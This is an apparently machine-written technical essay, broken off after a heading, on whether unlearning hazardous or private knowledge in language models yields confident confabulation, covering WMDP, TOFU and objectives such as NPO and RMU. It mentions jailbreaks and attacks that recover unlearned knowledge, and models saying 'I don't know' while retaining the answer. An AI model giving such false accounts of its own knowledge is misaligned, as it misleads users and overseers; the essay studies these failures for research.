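# Whether unlearned hazardous knowledge turns into confident confabulation

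## What machine unlearning is and how a model can answer afterwards

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. In a large language model, the target might be facts that would help someone build a biological weapon, or a private person's phone number. Most tests of unlearning check whether the model stops giving the right answer, not what it gives instead. It may answer that it does not know, produce gibberish, or state something false in the same confident tone as before. In each case, the model may still contain the right answer.

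Machine unlearning grew out of privacy law. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) connects much of the interest in it to Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Whether that right applies to trained models is still debated. If it does, one person's request would seem to force a company either to delete a model trained on the data of thousands of others or to train a new one at great expense. Unlearning is an attempt to find a cheaper way to comply.

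The second main purpose of unlearning is to reduce misuse. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers can get around refusals with specially written prompts ("jailbreaks"). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed unlearning as a further defence in *The WMDP Benchmark*, reasoning that a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model lacks. Hazardous knowledge is closer to a field of study, scattered over many papers that also contain ordinary science, whereas a privacy request concerns a particular person and often a handful of documents.

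### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, it runs the tokens through many layers of arithmetic, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The result is a score (a "logit") for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole answer is

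$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Under "greedy" decoding the software always takes the most probable token. Other settings draw at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Nothing in this loop checks whether a statement is true, and the model has no separate way to signal that it doesn't know something. It generates "I don't know" token by token like any other reply, so that reply has to be a more likely continuation of the question than the alternatives. If training has made it unlikely, a model with no information about the answer will still give one.

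The loop also contains no lookup step. During training, each passage of text slightly changes many weights, so each fact is spread across many weights that also serve other facts. Bogen and colleagues warn against picturing a model as a database, since nobody can cleanly find and delete one piece of information in its parameters. *GRAIL* (2025) measured the overlap by comparing the 10% of parameters with the largest gradients (roughly, those that matter most) for unlearning one body of knowledge with the top 10% for retaining another. Within a single domain, such as privacy, the two groups overlapped by up to 61%.

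Unlearning could also work by locating a fact in a model's weights and removing it, but researchers have had no independent record of where an ordinary model stores anything. Checking one localization technique against another therefore only measures whether the two agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) fixed the location in advance. They trained models on personal details of 1,200 synthetic people, divided into six groups, and let each group's details update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods did well when judged by the model's answers, but they were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers supplied the right location, even a simple method erased the details well. Clean deletion therefore seems possible in principle, though here it depended on the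 researchers having controlled where the details were stored.

Models also differ in how entangled their knowledge is. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) held the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms tried, removing the targeted knowledge did less damage to other knowledge in the less entangled models.

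### Forget set, retain set and retrained model

The *forget set* is the data or questions covering the knowledge to be removed, and the *retain set* is the data or questions covering what the model should keep. A *retrained model* is one that developers train again without the forget set, and a successfully unlearned model should resemble it.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training data, $\mathcal{D}_f$ the forget set and $\mathcal{D}_r$ everything else. A training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ turns the full data into weights $\theta = \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$, and retraining without the forget set gives $\theta_{-f} = \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_r)$. Two retrainings will not produce identical weights, because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. *Exact unlearning* therefore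 requires the unlearned weights to follow the same probability distribution as the retrained ones. Agreement between the two models on a list of test questions is not enough. *Approximate unlearning* accepts a looser match. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) states the goal in terms of answers, requiring the unlearned model's output distribution to come as close as possible to the retrained model's.

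The simplest exact method is to retrain the model from scratch. Some others save money by organising training so that a deletion requires rerunning only part of it, but even this is often too expensive for today's largest models. Researchers have proved guarantees for some approximate methods, but Bogen and colleagues point out that nearly all of these guarantees concern older kinds of model, such as classifiers, and do not carry over directly to generative AI. In practice, unlearning a language model usually means briefly training it further so that it performs worse on the forget set while its performance on the retain set stays steady. Researchers then have to test whether the unlearning worked.

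For hazardous knowledge, even the choice of forget set is a guess. Xu and colleagues note that a fact or skill may come from records nobody has identified, and that a convenient forget set can leave some of them out. Li and colleagues used biology papers as a stand-in for the hazardous part of the training data, and Wikipedia text as the retain set.

### Two benchmarks

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the usual test for hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues' published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) breaks down as about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions are proxies because experts wrote them about precursors, neighbours or components of dangerous knowledge and removed anything they judged sensitive. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. The evaluator takes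 the letter from A to D with the highest logit as the model's answer. An unlearning method does well if it lowers accuracy towards 25% without changing the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic subjects. This format is quick and makes models easy to compare, but it records a letter for every question, so a score near 25% doesn't show whether the model would say "I don't know" in conversation or make something up.

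*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), simulates the privacy case. The researchers used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, on topics such as birthplace, parents' occupations and books. They fine-tuned a model on all 200, then applied unlearning methods to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are fictional, the researchers know exactly where the model's information about them came from. They can also produce a reference model with little compute by repeating only the fine-tuning, leaving out the authors to be forgotten. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models.

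TOFU's scoring goes well beyond right and wrong. One measure is the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length, and another (ROUGE) is the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the true one. A third, the truth ratio, compares false answers with a true one. For a question $q$, write $s(a) = P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$ for the length-adjusted probability of an answer $a$ that is $|a|$ tokens long. Let $c$ be a paraphrase of the correct answer and $w_1, \dots, w_5$ five false answers in the same format. Then the truth ratio is

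$$R = \frac{s(w_1) + s(w_2) + \dots + s(w_5)}{5\,s(c)}.$$

A low ratio means that the model still assigns a higher probability to the truth than to false answers. Maini and colleagues compute these ratios over the whole forget set for both the unlearned model and the reference model, then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the two sets of ratios differ. The p-value is the "forget quality". A high value means the test detects no difference between the unlearned model and one that was never trained on those authors. None of the four methods they tried reached 0.05 when the task was to forget just two authors.

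### Four answers to one question

Suppose a model has learned from made-up biographies, like those in TOFU, that the novelist Maren Oskeld was born in Tromsø. A developer then makes the model unlearn her biography and asks it where she was born.

| Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|
| "Maren Oskeld was born in Tromsø, Norway." | Correct answer: unlearning has failed on this question |
| "I don't have any information about where she was born." | Abstention |
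| "Maren born born born born" | Noise |
| "Maren Oskeld was born in Aarhus, Denmark." | Confabulation |

Real models have given all three kinds of answer in the lower rows. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a model trained towards a pool of 100 stock refusals stopped reciting the invented authors' biographies and declined to answer. One of Maini and colleagues' unlearned models began a plausible sentence about an author's career, then repeated "running running running". *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks. After unlearning with RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activations on the targeted text, the model made up a description of the drug. After NPO, which lowers the probability of that text, it repeated abnormal tokens.

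A user who sees "Aarhus" cannot tell what has happened inside the model. If each town is a single token, Tromsø might have a probability of 0.95 before unlearning and 0.35 afterwards, with Aarhus now at 0.40. Greedy decoding would then print Aarhus, and a test based only on the printed answer would count the unlearning as a success. But a model that had never come across Oskeld would have no reason to favour Tromsø over hundreds of other towns, and might give it 0.01. Maini and colleagues describe a more extreme possibility, which they call an "illusion of forgetting", where the printed answer becomes wrong although the model gives the true one the same probability as before. The information that remains is a *recoverable trace*.

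A model that abstains may also retain traces of the knowledge. It may have learned to refuse whenever Oskeld's name comes up, with everything it knew about her intact. Xu and colleagues say that refusal alone does not establish removal. Even noise, which looks like stronger evidence of destruction, may reflect damage only to the last steps, where the model turns what it knows into words. Li and colleagues tested for this by training linear probes, simple classifiers that try to identify the right answer from a model's internal activations. On an early version of their unlearning method, the probes did only slightly better than chance. This is mild evidence of removal, but it rules out only the traces that this sort of probe can detect. Boglioni and colleagues cite several studies in which further training or specially built prompts brought supposedly unlearned knowledge back.

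Outcomes therefore differ in what the model outputs and in what knowledge it retains. A model may abstain, produce noise or confabulate whether or not a trace of the knowledge remains. Stopping a model from stating knowledge it retains is called *suppression*. Ren and colleagues sort methods by whether their designers intended removal or suppression. They argue that data protection law may demand removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may require only suppression. They also discuss recent findings that many methods meant to remove knowledge may in fact suppress it.

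### Confabulation, refusal and confidence

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines confabulation in the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The term covers cases where AI systems "generate and confidently present erroneous or false content" in response to prompts. It also covers answers that stray from the prompt or contradict earlier statements in the same conversation. The narrower sense relevant to unlearning is a fluent, specific and false answer, stated confidently. Many papers call this hallucination. NIST describes confabulation as a natural result of how the models work, because predicting likely text sometimes produces true statements and sometimes false ones.

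A refusal on policy grounds, such as "I can't share details about private individuals", makes no claim about Oskeld's birthplace, so it cannot be false about it. One would expect this response from a model that knows the answer and follows a rule. "I don't know" is a claim about the model's own knowledge, and it is false if the model still knows the answer. Gu and colleagues found that one method, which trains the model on "I don't know" answers, produced many refusals while the model kept much of the targeted knowledge. Their "rejection rate" counts refusals and statements of uncertainty together, so a high rate alone does not show which of the two the model gave.

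"Confident" is an ambiguous word here as well. It can describe the wording: "She was born in Aarhus" is confident, and "She may have been born in Aarhus, but I'm not sure" is not. It can also describe the probabilities behind the words. A common measure of the second kind is the entropy of the next token,

$$H = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid x)\,\log P(v \mid x),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. With the probability spread evenly over 50 towns it is $\log 50$, or about 3.9 using natural logarithms.

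The two senses of confidence, in wording and in probability, can easily differ. A model with its probability spread over 50 towns still names one of them, in a sentence that reads as firmly as if the model had been certain. Conversely, a model trained to refuse may put almost all its probability on the opening of "I don't know", so its entropy is low even though it is admitting ignorance. First-token entropy has a further weakness, since it may only reflect a choice between starting with "She" and starting with "Maren". Gu and colleagues measure both senses, by counting answers that refuse or express uncertainty and by computing first-token entropy. NIST's definition concerns wording, as does its warning that people come to believe false content because of how confidently the system states it. Readers see only the wording unless the developer also shows the probabilities.

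## How unlearning objectives shape what the model says

An unlearning method takes a finished model and trains it a little further. The developer writes down a loss, a number that is low when the model does what the developer wants, and software then nudges the weights again and again in whatever direction lowers it. Behaviour that doesn't affect the loss gets no correction. Most published methods use a loss with two parts, which Gu and colleagues write as

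$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\mathcal{L}_f(x,y;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\big[\mathcal{L}_r(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

As before, $\theta$ is the weights, $\mathcal{D}_f$ the forget set and $\mathcal{D}_r$ the retain set. The pair $(x,y)$ is a question and its answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set. The forget loss $\mathcal{L}_f$ falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, though what counts as worse depends on the method. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ rises if the model gets worse at what it should keep. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the retain loss counts. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies $\lambda$ to the forget loss instead, so a larger $\lambda$ there means more forgetting.

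The retain loss is usually either the ordinary training loss, $-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)$, computed on the retain set, or a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. Forget losses vary much more.

### Making the right answer unlikely

Ordinary training lowers $-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is zero when the model gives the right answer a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. *Gradient ascent* runs this backwards on the forget set. Its loss is

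$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

and the idea is that if the model learned a fact by moving downhill, moving uphill should undo the learning.

This loss has no lower bound. Cutting the answer's probability from 1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by about 4.6, and cutting it from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers it by another 4.6, even though the model has already stopped giving the answer by then. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show for a simple classifier that an example's effect on the weights does not shrink once the model has unlearned it, so the weights keep moving away at a steady rate. On TOFU, they found that forget quality rose briefly and then fell, while the model's general usefulness dropped quickly to zero. They call this "catastrophic collapse".

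Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), comes from a technique for training chatbots on pairs of replies, where people have marked one reply as better. NPO keeps only the worse half of each pair and puts the forget-set answer there. Write $P_0$ for the probabilities of a frozen copy of the original model, and $\rho = P_\theta(y\mid x)/P_0(y\mid x)$ for the answer's current probability as a fraction of its original one. Each forget-set answer then contributes

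$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\rho^{\beta}\right)$$

to the loss, which is the average of these contributions. The developer chooses the positive number $\beta$. The ratio $\rho$ starts at 1 and cannot go below 0. The logarithm therefore cannot go below $\log 1 = 0$, and the loss has a floor.

The floor matters because of what happens near it. NPO's push on each example equals gradient ascent's push multiplied by

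$$W = \frac{2\,P_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}}{P_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}+P_0(y\mid x)^{\beta}}.$$

At the start, $W$ is 1 and the two methods behave alike. With $\beta=1$, once the answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, $W$ is about 0.02 and the example contributes almost nothing. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For logistic regression, a much simpler model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the model's weights drift away in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

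By its formula, NPO's loss tends to zero as the ratio does, although Gu and colleagues describe it in an appendix as growing without limit like gradient ascent's. The loss reaches this minimum only at a probability of zero, which is below the roughly 0.01 that a retrained model might give Tromsø as Maren Oskeld's birthplace. Nothing in NPO stops training at the retrained model's value. A model that goes below it shows *over-suppression*, meaning that it gives the correct answer a lower probability than a model that never learned it would. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, a paper on models that take images as well as text, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn that an answer at the very bottom of the ranking is a form of "anti-knowledge" that someone could reverse.

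### Scrambling the activations or flattening the probabilities

RMU, the method that Li and colleagues proposed alongside the WMDP benchmark, has a forget loss that contains no answer at all. It works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Write $h_t$ for the activation that a chosen layer computes for token $t$ of a hazardous text, and $n$ for the number of tokens in the text. The loss, averaged over all such texts, is

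$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lVert h_t - c\,u\rVert^2,$$

where $u$ is a random vector and $c$ a positive number that sets its length. The double bars give the squared distance between the activation and the scaled random vector. A second term holds the activations on harmless text close to those of the original model.

RMU's forget loss is lowest when every token of hazardous text produces the same meaningless vector $c\,u$. Later layers still turn that vector into probabilities for the next token, but the loss doesn't constrain them, so the model could refuse, output a string of symbols or write a coherent paragraph of invented pharmacology.

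Entropy maximization does set a condition on the probabilities. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, proposed it because they thought nobody could predict what a properly retrained model would say about the forget set. They chose a more definite thing to imitate, a model with random weights, which knows nothing and guesses every token blindly. If $P_t$ is the model's distribution for token $t$ of a text with $n$ tokens, and $U$ gives each of the $K$ tokens in the vocabulary a probability of $1/K$, the loss for that text is

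$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t\,\Vert\,U\big).$$

The KL divergence from a uniform distribution equals $\log K - H(P_t)$, where $H$ is the entropy, so lowering the loss raises the entropy. The loss is bounded and reaches its minimum of zero when $P_t$ is uniform. Yuan and colleagues apply it to the tokens of both the question and the answer.

Maximizing entropy over the whole vocabulary trains a model to give every token the same probability, and a model that did so would write random strings. In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that this disturbs the small grammatical words that hold a sentence together. They instead equalize the probabilities of only the leading candidates, at the first tokens of a sensitive phrase. This preserves the grammar, but if the leading candidates are all towns, for example, the decoding software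 will still pick one.

### Training on "I don't know"

The remaining objective names an acceptable reply. The developer pairs each forget-set question $x$ with a refusal $r$, drawn from a pool of variants of "I don't know", and trains in the ordinary way. The loss for each pair is

$$-\log P_\theta(r\mid x).$$

The correct answer doesn't appear in this loss. A model can lower the loss a lot by changing the first token of its reply, for example by starting a reply about Oskeld with "I" instead of "Maren". The probability of "Tromsø" after "Maren Oskeld was born in" may hardly change, because the training replies never contain those words. Yuan and colleagues observe that this kind of tuning has little effect on the probability of the original answers. The loss therefore rewards suppressing knowledge, whether or not the knowledge is removed.

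A model that learns to refuse questions in the forget set also easily refuses those in the retain set, because the two look much alike. In Yuan and colleagues' TOFU runs, the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones fell at almost the same rate on both sets, because the model was refusing most retained questions too. Later methods add terms to the objective to prevent this.

Zhang and colleagues note that the same loss works with any "uninformed" reply, including random information that looks sensible. A developer who fills the pool of replies with invented birthplaces is training the model to confabulate, and some methods do this deliberately.

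Researchers classify these objectives differently. Yuan and colleagues call a method "targeted" if it specifies the reply and "untargeted" if it doesn't, and they count entropy maximization as untargeted. Zare Zade and colleagues put it with "I don't know" tuning, among the methods that train towards a fixed target, while Gu and colleagues group it with RMU. Entropy maximization is hard to classify because it sets a target for the probabilities without specifying a reply.

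### What takes the right answer's place

Gradient ascent and NPO specify which answer must become unlikely, but as Chen and colleagues note, such objectives "never specify what should replace it". Because the model's next-token probabilities must still add up to one, any probability the right answer loses goes to other answers. Which ones gain depends on the model's existing tendencies.

Suppose the model has four possible replies to the question of where Oskeld was born. Unlearning reduces the probability of the correct reply to zero, and the probabilities of the other three stay in the same proportion to one another.

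| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tromsø (right) | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Aarhus (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Bergen (wrong) | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| "I don't know" | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The three survivors held 0.20 between them and must now fill the whole space, so each grows fivefold. In general, if the right answer had probability $p_t$ and another answer had $p_s$, the other answer ends up with

$$p_s' = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}.$$

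Zhai and colleagues derive this from the formula that turns logits into probabilities. If training lowers only the right answer's logit, the gaps between the other answers' logits stay the same, and so do the ratios between those answers' probabilities.

"I don't know" has become five times as likely, but the most likely reply is now a wrong city, and a user who samples from the model will get a wrong city four times out of five. Abstention could become the most likely reply only if it had been the second most likely before unlearning. If the 0.10 and the 0.04 in the table were swapped, the same objective would produce a model whose most likely reply is "I don't know."

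Greedy decoding also switches to Aarhus early. While the probability of Tromsø, the right city, is falling, Aarhus gets half of the probability not assigned to Tromsø, so it becomes the output as soon as Tromsø drops below one third.

Forbidding more answers helps less than one might hope. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes suppressing the model's most confident alternatives along with the target. In the illustration, removing Aarhus as well as Tromsø would leave Bergen with a probability of 0.60 and "I don't know" with 0.40.

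They proposed this because the next most likely reply is often the same fact in other words. They applied NPO to a small Llama model on TOFU and asked which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in. The probability of the original answer, that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience", fell from 0.98 to 0.06. This looked like good progress by the usual scores, but the model now replied, "She mainly writes in English."

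To see whether such cases were typical, Li, Wang and colleagues collected many possible replies from the original model, sorted them into bands by likelihood and tracked each band's probability during training. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the most likely band gained probability as the target lost it. Gradient ascent later destroyed this pattern along with the rest of the model, but NPO kept it. A language model judge rated NPO's answers as much closer in meaning to the originals than a retrained model's. This is direct evidence that probability moves to replies the model already favoured, though it comes from one small model and one benchmark. Because the judge scored similarity of meaning, the result is better evidence about leaks by paraphrase than about how often the model invents something.

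The same problem appears in models that describe images. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that penalizing a visual concept can move probability to unrelated objects that are not in the picture. It proposes rewarding a broader term that is still true, such as "dog" for a particular breed. The proof that this reduces false descriptions assumes that the original model already gave the broader terms some probability, so the result also depends on the model's behavior before unlearning.

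### Why real updates can end in noise

The illustration kept the other replies in the same proportions, but real training changes them, even in the simplest case. If the logits could move freely, one step of gradient ascent would lower the right answer's logit in proportion to $1-p_t$ and raise every other logit in proportion to that reply's own probability. With the numbers in the table, the first step lowers Tromsø's logit by 0.20 units and raises Aarhus's by 0.10, Bergen's by 0.06 and that of "I don't know" by 0.04. The most likely wrong answer rises most, so its lead over "I don't know" grows. By the time Tromsø's probability is close to zero, Aarhus has more than the 0.50 shown in the table and "I don't know" has less than the 0.20, so the table overstates abstention. Gradient ascent also doesn't stop at that point on its own.

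Logits cannot change independently, however, because they all come from the same weights, so an update meant for one answer changes the scores of many others. In Li, Wang and colleagues' theory, the effect of a training step has three parts: the direct push just described, the adjustment that keeps the probabilities adding up to one, and a term for how strongly an update on one example affects another. The last term depends on how the two examples share the model's weights, which a developer can't choose.

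Gradient ascent and NPO also usually act on the whole reply. In "Maren Oskeld was born in Tromsø, Norway", only a few tokens carry the secret, but training also lowers the probability of "was", "born" and "in". After hundreds of answers with similar wording, the model gets somewhat worse at ordinary grammar. Zhai and colleagues partly attribute incoherent output to this. Gu and colleagues add that a model can make the right answer relatively less likely by raising the scores of tokens unrelated to the question, which satisfies the training objective just as well.

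When Li, Wang and colleagues asked their gradient-ascent model about the professions of an invented author's parents, it repeated the word "always" over and over. The model scored 0.00, the best possible score, on all three measures of remaining knowledge.

*ReLearn* (2025) calls the shift from wrong answers to noise a "seesaw". In a Llama 2 model that had several plausible candidates for the next token, suppressing the most likely one first promoted the second most likely, and NPO stopped there. Gradient ascent kept suppressing each new top token until the probability was scattered over random tokens. In a Gemma model that started with one dominant candidate and no strong alternatives, suppression spread the probability more evenly over random tokens. The renormalization formula suggests that the models differed because scaling up the remaining probabilities produces a clear second choice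 only if one token already stands out among them.

Gu and colleagues found that models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods concentrated their first-token probability on a few rare or irrelevant tokens when answering biology questions. This finding and the one in *ReLearn* can both be right, because the models, data and amounts of training all differed. Together, they mean that we can't tell from incoherent text how uncertain a model's underlying probabilities are.

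### How the retain loss favours fluent answers

The retain loss counteracts this damage. It rises when an update makes the model worse at writing ordinary sentences, and later updates restore that ability. On TOFU, the retain set consists of questions about the other invented authors, so unlearning keeps training the model to answer questions about an author with a fluent sentence and a specific name, place or title. The forget loss lowers the probability of the particular names and places in the forget set, so the model can satisfy both losses by keeping the sentence and changing the name.

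Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain loss preserves answer templates while NPO removes the facts, which gives "similar templates but incorrect entities". They proposed this to explain a result that surprised them when they used NPO to remove a tenth of TOFU's authors. As they raised the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 5, general usefulness rose throughout, as expected, but forget quality also rose until the weight reached about 2, and then fell. These results are consistent with the conjecture but don't establish it, because the researchers measured forget quality and usefulness and did not count fabrications.

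In an example of this pattern from Yuan and colleagues, the model had to give the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date. The right answer was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After NPO with a retain loss, the model replied, "The author's name is Fatima Al-Sabah," and correctly repeated the place and date from the question.

A model's facts may also be easier to damage than its grammar. Zare Zade and colleagues took a model trained on TOFU and gradually blurred its attention, the mechanism that lets it draw on particular earlier tokens as it processes each new one. They separated the tokens that carried facts from those that only provided sentence structure. As the blurring increased, the model got worse at both, but much more sharply at the facts. This is only suggestive, because blurring attention is not the same as gradient ascent or NPO. If those methods do damage in the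 same order, there will be a stage at which the model writes well but gets its facts wrong, and a strong retain loss would help keep it at that stage.

Gradient ascent and NPO do not reward a model for saying "I don't know" about a forgotten author. TOFU's retain set contains questions with factual answers, so the retain loss penalizes the model for saying it about a retained author. Because the forget-set questions look so similar, the tendency to answer probably carries over to them. When a developer trains on "I don't know" instead, the tendency to refuse carries over to the retain set.

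Whether fluent fabrication counts as a success depends on the goal. Zhang and colleagues want the unlearned model to imitate a retrained one, and they present wrong but readable answers as better than gibberish or blanket refusal. Yuan and colleagues consider such answers hazardous because readers may believe and spread them, and the person who requested the deletion might then have to reveal the truth to correct the error.

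The retain loss also does not always confine made-up answers to the forget set. Yuan and colleagues asked another NPO-trained model about Yevgeny Grimkov, an author whose details it was supposed to retain. Grimkov had published nine novels, but the model replied that he had published five and listed six titles, two of which were repeats.

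## Why a model that never learned a fact may still invent it

The false answer about Yevgeny Grimkov was clearly damage, because his details were in the retain set. An invented answer about an author in the forget set is harder to judge, because a model that had never seen the author might have invented one too. The field's usual goal is to match a model that never saw the forget set, and *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) calls this goal the gold standard. On TOFU, researchers usually check the match with the forget quality score.

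### How forget quality works

The calculation starts from the truth ratio, which is the average probability of five false answers divided by the probability of a true one. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the false answers by changing the fact but keeping the sentence structure. For example, the true answer gives Carmen Montenegro's main genre as historical fiction, and a false one gives it as romance. The true answer is a paraphrase of the training data, because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording used in training.

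A model that knows Maren Oskeld's biography might give the true sentence about her birthplace a length-adjusted probability of 0.60 and the false ones an average of 0.12, a false-to-true ratio of 0.2. A model that had never encountered her might give 0.25 to both, for a ratio of 1. *KUDA* (2026) treats a ratio near 1 as the sign of successful unlearning, since the model then can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But even a never-taught model won't have a ratio of exactly 1 on every question, because some false answers happen to sound likelier than the truth. Forget quality therefore compares the unlearned model's full set of ratios with the never-taught model's.

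Each forget-set question gives one ratio for the unlearned model and one for the reference model. With two authors to forget, that makes 40 ratios each. For any value $r$, let $F_u(r)$ be the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are no larger than $r$, and $F_{\text{ref}}(r)$ the same share for the reference model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \max_r \big|F_u(r) - F_{\text{ref}}(r)\big|.$$

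If 90% of the unlearned model's ratios are at or below 0.5 but only 30% of the reference model's are, $D$ is at least 0.6. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues preferred this test to a t-test, which compares only averages. They preferred truth ratios to raw probabilities because randomness in training alone can make two reference models differ in raw probability.

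In the paper's own comparisons, two different models trained on the same 180 authors scored a p-value of 0.90 when tested on those authors. Comparing a Llama 2 model trained on all 200 authors with one trained on only 180 gave a score of about $2\times10^{-19}$ on the 20 authors left out of the second model's training.

A high p-value does not show that the two models are alike, because small forget sets make differences hard to detect. By the usual approximation, $D$ must exceed about 0.30 to push the p-value below 0.05 with 40 questions, but only about 0.14 with 200. A model with $D = 0.2$ would therefore pass on two authors (40 questions) and fail on ten (200 questions). *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports this effect, with the p-values of all methods falling when the forget set grew fivefold.

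The test also records only the probabilities of six fixed sentences per question, not anything the model writes, so it cannot distinguish between abstention, noise and confabulation. In the same 2026 experiments, one method reached a p-value of 0.58 only because its output had collapsed. Yuan and colleagues followed a model through successive rounds of entropy maximization. After the first round, it still recited the true answer about one author's parents, and the p-value was about $10^{-13}$. After the second, it printed random fragments, and the p-value rose to 0.29. After the third, it was still printing fragments, but the p-value had fallen to about $10^{-14}$. The researchers attribute the brief peak to the true answers' probabilities passing through the reference model's level as they fell.

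Cho and colleagues found that forget quality can also improve while the model still reproduces answers from the forget set word for word. Gradient ascent on data about two authors raised forget quality from about $10^{-21}$ to $10^{-5}$, but it made only the paraphrases unlikely, not the original sentences. The model still failed the test, since $10^{-5}$ is far below 0.05. Forget quality remains in use, and *TULIP* (2026) applies it to TOFU and to question-and-answer pairs about a sales contract.

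### What the reference model says

In October 2024, Yuan and colleagues took a reference model, a Llama 2 fine-tuned only on the TOFU authors to be kept, and asked it about the others. They had GPT-4o compare each answer with the true one and mark it as a hallucination if it responded directly to the question and contradicted the facts. Apologies and admissions of ignorance did not count. GPT-4o marked 74% of the answers as hallucinations. One answer described Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father as a "renowned makeup artist" and her mother as a research scientist. In TOFU, her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed.

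The other 26% could include lucky guesses and answers too vague to contradict anything, as well as abstentions. GPT-4o's instructions didn't mention confidence, so 74% is only the rate of direct, false answers.

The reference model had never seen the true answers, yet its answers scored 0.41 against them on ROUGE. This weakens one of Yuan and colleagues' own criticisms of forget quality. When they used NPO to remove two authors, the p-value was 0.92 but ROUGE stayed at 0.42, which they read as insufficient unlearning. The reference model scored about the same on a larger forget set, so an overlap of that size is poor evidence of a leak. More worryingly, they also found with a separate classifier that 27.5% of the NPO model's answers still implied the true one, although some of those may have been good guesses.

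Cho and colleagues looked at the probabilities behind such guesses. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model on TOFU, leaving out 20 of its fictitious authors, and asked it for the profession of the father of one of them, Hsiao Yun-Hwa. Its most probable answers were a professional videographer (about 0.30, converted from log-likelihoods, as are the other figures), a respected dermatologist in Taipei (0.15) and a professional massage therapist (0.09). Neither "I don't know" nor the correct answer, "civil engineer", was among the top ten.

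The researchers then trained two more copies that differed only in the random element of training. The Taipei dermatologist was a likely answer in both, with probabilities of about 0.41 and 0.18. The videographer dropped to 0.06 in one copy and below 0.01 in the other. The kind of answer was therefore stable, but the specific answer the model invented depended partly on chance. For this reason, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) defines the ideal reference as the whole distribution of models that retraining could produce.

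These results also bear on Yuan and colleagues' reason for proposing entropy maximization, which is that an ideal retrained model's behaviour is unpredictable. They point out that retraining takes a lot of compute, that every relevant passage is hard to find, and that a model writing free text can respond in many ways. On TOFU, where the training data are known and retraining takes little compute, the general pattern of the retrained model's responses was fairly predictable. Their argument still holds for a commercial chatbot, because TOFU's reference model is made by repeating only a short fine-tuning stage and gives little evidence of how a fully retrained chatbot would respond.

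### Whether an invented answer is a failure

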